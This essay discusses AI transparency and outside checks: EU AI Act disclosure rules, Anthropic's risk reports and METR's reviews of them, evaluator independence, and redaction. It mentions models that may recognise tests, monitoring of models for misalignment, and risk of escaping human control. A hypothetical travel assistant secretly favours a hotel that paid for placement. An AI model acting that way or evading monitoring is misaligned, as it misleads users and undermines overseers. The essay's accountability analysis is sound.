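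Actions that cost a developer money are better evidence of its motives than promises. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of such actions, including support for a California AI safety law and strict safeguards against biological weapons. Calvin had pointed out, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the listed actions were costly but argues that other considerations forced several of them, which would make those actions weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives.

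### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosures compulsory. Three of its articles deal directly with transparency, but much of the information they require goes to regulators or other companies.

| Article | What companies must do | Who gets the information | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and label deepfakes | Users and the public | August 2026 |
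| 50 | Mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect | Anyone with suitable software | August 2026, with a few more months planned for older systems |
| 53 | Publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | The public | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| 53 | Document the model and its testing | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model | The same |
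| 13 | Explain the accuracy, limits and oversight of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants | The organisation using the system | Originally August 2026 |

Postponement affects Article 13 most. EU lawmakers moved to delay the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for most of them. Even when Article 13 applies, an employer would receive the instructions for a hiring system but a job applicant would not.

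Article 50 would require that Elena be told she was dealing with AI, which she already knew. Article 53 would let her read a summary of the model's training data. The company behind the travel app would receive more information about the model, but none of the three articles would require it to tell her that a hotel had paid for its place on the list.

Regulators can still protect users who never see the information that companies submit. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it misleading information. This gives Elena some reason to believe what providers tell the Commission, even though she will never read it.

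### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic claims that the models are very unlikely to have severe unintended aims that it has failed to notice and that affect their behaviour in all situations. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In one section, Claude reviews the assessment, but this is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

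In October, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

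The reason for METR's verdict affects how long it will remain true. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. A developer that relies on this verdict therefore has to make its case again for each stronger model.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence they read was true.

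### What makes an outside check worth something

Users have more reason to trust a check if the checker can give an unwelcome answer without suffering for it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR isn't independent enough. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it gives METR.

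METR's record is evidence that its ties to Anthropic don't prevent it from criticising the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. An evaluator that publishes unfavourable findings gives readers more reason to believe its favourable ones. But this doesn't answer the objection about authority, since a critical review can't force a company to change anything.

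Independence also depends on who controls publication. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. But a company could seriously mislead readers by using a veto to select which reviews are published. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones, so that a safe system is 4.5 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one. A company could commission five such reviews and publish only a favourable one. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, at least one would approve a dangerous system about 67% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

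Reviewers' access also matters. The October review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal report. That month, Anthropic announced it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An example from November shows how much access can reveal. Anthropic had said publicly that AI sped up its research a lot, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of its report, where it gave a central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*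 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not see most of the evidence for its broader findings. Anthropic said this was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether this affected its findings, so readers at least know how much they are taking on METR's word.

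Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Accountants check a company's books against established rules, but AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. If she is right, an honest evaluator with full access could still not know what to measure. Publishing the evidence would at least let other researchers find mistakes in it.

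The last requirement is that false statements should cost something. Suppose Elena's travel company earns €2 million from hidden payments and has a 10% chance of being caught. If a fine is its only worry, honesty pays only when the fine is above €20 million:

> smallest effective fine = gain from the false statement ÷ chance of detection

Better access raises the chance of detection, so a smaller fine can have the same deterrent effect. Auditors also need something to lose when they miss a problem, because otherwise an auditor that loses a client whenever it reports one has good reason not to look too closely.

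METR's reviews concern catastrophic harm, so they don't cover how Joan's agent counts receipts. A consumer group could test that with ordinary accounts by uploading duplicate receipts to several tax agents and publishing the results. It wouldn't need the companies' permission, and they couldn't veto its findings. But someone would probably have to see the contracts to learn why Elena's assistant preferred the more expensive hotel.
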